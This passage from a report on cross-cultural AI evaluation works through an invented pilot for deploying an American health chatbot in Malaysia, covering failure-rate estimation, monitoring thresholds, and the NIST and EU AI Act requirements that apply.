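The organisers used programs to group the English answers by subject, and read those in other languages themselves with help from the participants. They listed four things besides language that could affect the results: how widespread a prejudice is, whether the model has learned it, whether safeguards block it, and whether the tester's prompt was good enough to trigger it. They looked for patterns only in the successful attempts, so a deployer that wants a failure rate has to keep the harmless conversations too.

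A second round took place online in December 2024, with 308 participants from seven countries. They flagged 3,104 answers, and annotators accepted 61% of them, almost the same share as in Singapore. The experts who met in person averaged about 25 accepted answers in half a day, while the online participants averaged about six over 12 days. Remote testing can therefore bring in more people, but a deployer shouldn't expect as many accepted answers from each of them.

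### A health assistant in Malaysia

Suppose a company tested an English-language health assistant in the United States and now wants to launch it in Malaysia. The figures in this example are invented. The American test found 30 failures in 3,000 representative conversations, a rate of 1.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 1.4%. The rate in Malaysia may be different.

The company asks local doctors and the staff of a health helpline what people are likely to send. They expect half of the conversations to be in English on subjects the American test covered, such as colds and cholesterol. They expect another 20% to be in English on subjects it didn't cover, such as dengue fever, traditional remedies and taking diabetes medicine while fasting for Ramadan. They expect the remaining 30% to be in Malay or a mixture of Malay and English, because people will write that way even though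 the company advertises the product in English.

If the American rate holds for the first half, those conversations contribute 0.5 percentage points to the Malaysian failure rate. The old test provides no evidence about the other half, which could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points. Before the pilot, the company can therefore say only that the Malaysian rate is between about 0.5% and 50.5%, a far wider range than the 0.7–1.4% interval that was accurate for Americans.

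The company then recruits Malaysians to use the assistant for their own questions and collects 100 conversations of each kind. Malaysian doctors judge the answers.

| Kind of conversation | Expected share of use | Failures in pilot |
|---|---|---|
| English, subjects covered by the American test | 50% | 1 of 100 |
| English, local subjects | 20% | 6 of 100 |
| Malay or mixed | 30% | 9 of 100 |

Let W_k be the expected share of kind k, f_k its failure rate in the pilot and n_k the number of pilot conversations. The overall estimate and its standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, are

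F = Σ W_k f_k

SE = √( Σ W_k² f_k (1 − f_k) / n_k )

The estimate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% + 0.3 × 9% = 4.4%, with a standard error of 1.1 points. A rough 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from 2.2% to 6.6%. With only 300 conversations, the company has raised its estimate to more than four times the American rate and cut its uncertainty from 50 points to a little over four.

The pilot found the same 1% failure rate on familiar subjects as the old test, so the company might use the old test's 3,000 American conversations to estimate that rate. This narrows the interval only slightly, to 2.5–6.3%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from conversations the Americans never had. The company would gain more by moving 80 of the pilot's 100 conversations on familiar subjects to Malay and mixed-language users. If it found the same failure rates, the interval would be 2.8–6.0%.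 The company should still test some familiar subjects, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and so is weak evidence that Malaysian and American standards agree.

The company could also ask the American doctors to judge the pilot, using translations where necessary. Suppose they find one, two and five failures in the three groups, which gives an overall rate of 2.4%. The increase from 1.0% to 2.4% comes from the different questions, and the increase from 2.4% to 4.4% comes from the different judges. Some of the second increase may reflect the Americans' ignorance of local medicines rather than a more relaxed standard, so the doctors should discuss the cases on which they disagree.

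The confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the expected shares. If 60% of the conversations turned out to be in Malay or a mixture, with 30% on familiar subjects and 10% on local subjects in English, the estimated failure rate would rise to 6.3% even if the assistant stayed the same. The company can't measure these shares reliably until people start using the product.

### Release and monitoring

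Suppose the company decided before the pilot not to launch with a failure rate above 2%. The whole interval lies above that limit, so the company should fix the assistant and run another pilot with new conversations, because a model trained on the first 300 may do well on them and still fail on similar questions.

If the repaired assistant passes, the company can offer it to a small random share of Malaysian users. Volunteers would be easier to find but may be healthier, younger or better at English than other users. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends field testing alongside red-teaming, to find out whether weaknesses that attackers exploit also appear in regular use and whether repeated queries expose new ones. Starting with a small group limits the damage if the pilot was misleading.

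The company also needs a rule for when to withdraw the assistant. For example, it could review 1,000 random conversations and withdraw the assistant if 30 or more contain failures. If the true failure rate is 2%, the chance of withdrawing it unnecessarily is about 2%. If the true rate is 4%, the chance of withdrawing it is about 96%. The company should also decide beforehand how often it will check, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Ten independent checks with a 2% chance each have an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

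A single overall threshold can miss a failure that affects a small group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 conversations are in Tamil and ten of those fail, while the other 950 contain ten failures. The total is 20, well below the threshold, although one in five Tamil conversations produces a harmful answer. The company therefore needs separate thresholds for each language and for users it knows to be vulnerable. For the most serious failures, such as encouraging suicide, the company should suspend the responsible feature after one confirmed case, because it could only estimate a reliable rate after more people had been hurt.

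### What official guidance and law ask

American guidance on these questions is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) for organisations of any size that build or use AI. In the framework's online Playbook, NIST asks them to understand and document the types of users they expect, what those users expect, where they will use the system, and the relevant laws and norms. It suggests studying the geographic area and cultural norms of the intended setting, or a similar one, and including people with experience of that setting in the team.

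The Playbook also suggests that an organisation set a maximum level of risk above which it will not deploy a system, or will retire one already in use. If the risks are too difficult to work out, the organisation may consider not deploying at all. NIST treats risk management as continuous, so testing before launch is not enough. But the framework sets no sample size or acceptable failure rate, so a company can follow its wording with either a thorough local pilot or a few pages of general description.

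NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so the advice to check that teams are demographically diverse may disappear. A deployer would still have practical reasons to recruit people who know its users.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its most relevant duties do not apply yet. These duties cover systems the Act classifies as high-risk, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Article 10 requires training and testing data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A company that had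 tested a recruitment tool only on Americans would struggle to show that its data met this requirement for Portugal. Article 27 requires public bodies and some other deployers to identify the groups of people their use of a system is likely to affect.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law regulates.

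The delay does not cover every duty. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists obligations that kept their original date, including transparency rules for systems that interact directly with people. A chatbot in Europe must therefore generally disclose that it is a machine, but this rule does not require its provider to find out who is using it. The Act also requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models but does not specify which population the testers should come from.

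Neither NIST's framework nor the EU AI Act would require the company in the example to run its pilot. The framework is voluntary, and the Act does not cover a product offered and used only in Malaysia. Even in the EU, a general chatbot that happens to answer health questions may fall outside the Act's high-risk rules.

### Cost, privacy and differences within a country

IMDA describes human red-teaming and annotation as "very resource-intensive" and is looking for ways to automate some of the work. The invented Malaysian pilot is modest by comparison. If two doctors each spent ten minutes on each of the 300 conversations, they would need 100 hours in total. But halving the width of the confidence interval would take about four times as many conversations, and each additional language needs its own sample. A small company might reasonably launch in English and Malay first and tell users which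 languages it has not tested.

Sharing results would reduce the cost. IMDA argues that nobody can test every language and culture alone, so countries need a common method that lets them rely on one another's results. However, Kennedy and colleagues observe that independent large-scale red-teaming has broad support but that few people have done it. A shared result is useful only if its report describes who tested the system, in which languages, and who judged the answers.

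Privacy limits how much a deployer can learn. Removing a patient's age, illnesses and family circumstances from a log protects the patient, but those facts may be what makes an answer dangerous. In the pilot, the company can ask participants to let doctors read their full conversations, and delete the conversations afterwards. After launch, it could let a small group of clinicians see full conversations from users who agree, and give everyone else only summaries. People with the most sensitive problems may refuse, so the reviewed sample could look safer than the rest.

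A similar conflict arises when a company wants to know whether its system fails more often for one ethnic or religious group. It needs to know who belongs to the group, but data protection law restricts that information. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the European amendments make this somewhat easier by extending the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain kinds of bias. Users may still be unwilling to reveal their religion to a health app, so a deployer may learn more from a paid panel whose members have agreed to share it.

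The category "Malaysian" also covers people who differ by region, language, religion and class. In the Singapore exercise, prompts about people from the north and south of the peninsula, and about the peninsula and East Malaysia, produced biased answers. The in-person tests for Malaysia were in English and Malay, although many Malaysians speak a Chinese language or Tamil at home. With an average of six experts per country, the organisers could not have represented every region, religion and class. IMDA reports that IndiaAI, an Indian government programme, was considering a follow-up covering several regions of India and languages other than Hindi.

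The invented pilot has the same weakness. If only ten of its 100 Malay or mixed-language conversations came from East Malaysia and none failed, the true failure rate there could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Dividing a country into smaller groups leaves too few conversations in each, so the company has to decide which differences matter for its product. For a health assistant, language and access to a doctor probably matter more than which state a person comes from, and local clinicians could tell the company where that assumption is wrong.
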